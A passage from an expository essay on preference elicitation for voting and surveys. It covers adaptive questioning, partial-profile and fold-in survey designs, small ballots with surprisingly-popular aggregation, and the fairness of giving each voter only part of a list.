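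*Preference Elicitation and Robust Winner Determination for Single- and Multi-winner Social Choice* (Lu, 2020) presents such methods as a way to ease the burden on voters, but the number of questions is only a rough guide to that burden. When Lu and Boutilier instead asked each voter for her favourite sushi, then her second favourite and so on, 3.4 answers per voter were enough. But a voter who considers two sushi at a time needs nine comparisons to pick a favourite from ten. If she started afresh with the remaining sushi for each answer, 3.4 answers would take about 26 comparisons, more than twice the number of pairwise questions.

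The computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm had earlier shown that, under several common voting rules, organisers may need nearly complete rankings in the worst case, and that deciding whom to ask can be computationally hard. Lu and Boutilier's savings depend on real preferences being easier to handle than these worst cases. In their simulations, the savings became much smaller as the rankings became more random.

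Conitzer also found that structure makes some preferences much easier to elicit. Suppose residents are choosing among ten possible sizes for a park, and each resident likes a size less the further it is from her ideal in either direction. She can find her favourite with four comparisons by repeatedly halving the range. She then needs at most eight more to merge the larger and smaller sizes into a full ranking. Without this structure, ranking ten options can require 22 comparisons. Some of the later questions may be hard, though, such as whether she prefers a park that is slightly too small or slightly too large.

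### Waiting, strategy and audits

Lu and Boutilier's simulated voters always answered in line with their recorded rankings. Real voters make mistakes, but the program treats every answer as certain. The Dublin voters used in the simulation were also unusual because they ranked all twelve candidates, which only 8% of the 43,942 ballots did.

Timing is another practical problem because, as Lu and Boutilier (2011) acknowledge, each question depends on all the previous answers from other voters. The sushi vote took about 59,000 comparisons. If people answered them one at a time and took five seconds each, the vote would last about 82 hours, and voters wouldn't know when their next question was coming. Kalech and colleagues proposed asking larger groups of questions in a few rounds. This reduces waiting, but people answer some questions that turn out to be unnecessary.

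The questions can also reveal how the vote is going. Suppose a playground supporter gets a late question about whether she prefers the library or the trees. She may guess that the library is the playground's main rival and choose the trees to deny the library a point. An ordinary ballot would not give her this clue. Lu and Boutilier note that a group of voters could exploit such information.

Adaptive ballots are harder to audit than identical ones. To check the result, officials need a record of every question, the order of the answers and the exact version of the software. That record could threaten the secrecy of the vote, because a distinctive series of questions may help identify a voter. If the playground wins but turns out to be impossible to build, the answers may not show which project came second, because the city saved effort by not collecting that information. It may then have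 to contact voters again.

### Giving each person part of the survey

Dividing a survey among many people avoids most of these problems, because organisers can prepare all the questions in advance. The simplest method is blocking, which splits a long list of questions into several shorter surveys. Organisers can also use partial profiles, which vary only a few attributes in each question, similar to the overlapping health states that Jonker and colleagues tested.

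*A comparison of partial profile designs for discrete choice experiments* (Kessels, Jones and Goos, 2012) describes a survey that used both methods. The makers of a statistics program wanted to know how its users liked their graphs to look. They wrote 120 questions, each comparing two graphs that differed in three of seven attributes. Each user answered 15 questions, and each group of eight users together answered all 120.

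In a balanced design, each attribute varies equally often, and each pair of attributes varies together equally often. With seven attributes, seven questions that each vary three attributes are enough to vary every attribute three times and every pair once.

Some researchers argue that people can cope with long lists of attributes, since they choose breakfast cereals from crowded supermarket shelves without much trouble. For Kessels and colleagues, the stronger reason for partial profiles is that they limit shortcuts. If three of seven attributes vary in each question, someone who always chooses the cheapest product has to consider something else in eight or nine of 15 questions, because the products cost the same. As with overlap, the disadvantage is that each attribute varies less often, so estimates are less precise for people who would have weighed everything anyway.

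Medical researchers use these designs to study complicated treatments. *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* (Fischer, Sadler and colleagues, 2025) divided 1,200 questions into 100 versions of 12. Each question showed five of eight attributes, and a note above it told patients to assume the other three were the same for every treatment. The analysis included 583 patients, about six per version.

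*Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* (Schoefs, Vermeire and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned survey with 14 attributes, four of which appear in each question. Each patient answers 15 questions and so sees a given attribute only about four times. One attribute, how patients receive the treatment, has five levels, so the answers can't show much about how any one patient values each level. Smaller questions don't necessarily make the trade-offs easy. The four patients who tried the survey found the questions easy to understand, but some found them difficult to answer.

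Leaving attributes out can also change the answers. *The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* (Goossens, Jonker and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier study that divided the attributes into blocks. In that study, the estimated importance of the attributes common to all blocks depended on which other attributes people saw. This may be another example of masking, with people using the visible attributes to guess the missing ones.

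### Showing everything with less detail

Goossens and colleagues used 15 attributes to measure the burden of a chronic lung disease, and tried to keep them all visible without asking people to compare each one separately. Thirteen of the attributes belonged to three groups: symptoms, physical limitations and mental problems. When a group was "folded in", all its attributes had the same level, so a patient might have moderate physical limitations of every kind. The levels could differ when the group was "folded out".

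People had five things to compare when everything was folded in (the three groups and the two remaining attributes) and nine when the five mental problems were folded out. The researchers interviewed 282 patients and 250 members of the public by telephone. Interviewees had the questions in front of them and compared patients first with everything folded in, then with one group folded out.

Folding out a group roughly halved the scale parameter, so the error variance was about 4.5 times as large. Tiredness may explain some of the increase, since the folded-out questions always came later, although other studies have found little fatigue in surveys of this length.

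The format also changed what seemed important. Among patients, physical limitations had more than twice as much weight when folded out as when folded in, symptoms had 49% more, and mental problems had 39% more. Either the extra detail drew people's attention to a group or the folded-in version made them overlook it, and the data don't establish which weight is right.

That uncertainty affects the final results. Goossens and colleagues used the answers to build an index on which the worst possible health scores 100. Physical limitations account for about 26 of those points with the folded-in weights and 39 with the folded-out weights. The researchers chose a compromise of about 34. Folding may still be better than dropping attributes, but they didn't compare it with partial profiles.

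### Small ballots for long lists

A city can divide a long list of projects in the same way. Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy described one method, the pairwise wiki survey, in 2015. People choose between two ideas at a time, answer as many questions as they like and can add their own ideas. New York's city government started one with 25 ideas for its environmental plan. About 1,400 people made almost 32,000 choices, or 22 each on average. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from the public, so a fixed ballot would not have included them.

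*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) tested small ballots on questions with known answers. Its 432 participants judged 36 countries by population, 36 films by earnings or 36 paintings by price, with five items on each ballot. In most formats, they also predicted how others would answer.

Asking people to predict others' answers can help when most people are wrong. Suppose 65 of 100 people think that São Paulo is the capital of Brazil, and they expect 80% of people to agree. The other 35 know that it isn't but expect 70% of people to get it wrong. On average, people predict that 76.5% will say "yes", but only 65% do. "No" is therefore more popular than expected, so the "surprisingly popular" method correctly selects it.

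Rankings that used predictions were significantly closer to the truth than those from votes alone. Marking the top two of five items and predicting the two that other people would mark worked about as well as ranking all five and predicting everyone else's ranking. Response times were similar for most formats, and most people found the questions fairly easy.

Hosseini and colleagues chose ballots in a way that made the full ranking easier to reconstruct. The five items on a ballot were always six places apart in the true order, so nobody had to compare the largest country with the second largest. The items formed six separate chains, each spaced evenly from the top of the list to the bottom. If people ranked each chain correctly, a researcher could line up the chains, break ties at random and get about 93% of all pairs right. A city that doesn't know the true order can't design its ballots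 this way. The comparison between votes with and without predictions is still fair, because both used the same ballots.

A more important limit is that the method is meant to find facts that most people don't know. It could help estimate which playground site would attract more children, but it makes much less sense for deciding which playground residents want. If 30% of residents support a skate park when everyone expected 10%, that is surprising, but 70% still don't support it.

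### Equal influence and the individual voter

When people see only part of a list, some never get to vote on the project that matters most to them. Suppose a city shows each resident five of 36 projects, chosen at random, and 20 residents badly need one of the 36, a wheelchair ramp. Each of the 20 has a 14% chance of seeing the ramp on their ballot. On average, fewer than three will see it, and there is a 5% chance that none will. Random samples of thousands of voters give a reliable estimate of support for popular projects, but they can easily miss a small group with a strong need. The city could let everyone add one project of their choice to their ballot, although well-organised groups would probably make more use of this.

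Letting people answer as many questions as they like creates a different inequality. If one person answers 200 pairwise questions and 20 people answer ten each, a simple count gives that person half the influence. Salganik and Levy instead estimated how each participant would have answered the remaining questions and gave every participant equal weight. This stops the most active person from dominating, but most of the opinions attributed to less active participants are predicted from other people's answers.

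Such predictions may be good enough for research into average tastes. They are harder to justify in a binding vote, where a resident can reasonably expect officials to count what she chose. They also fit poorly with the method of equal shares, which spends each voter's part of the budget on projects she supports. If she saw only five projects, the city would have to limit her share to those five or spend it on projects that a model predicts she would like.
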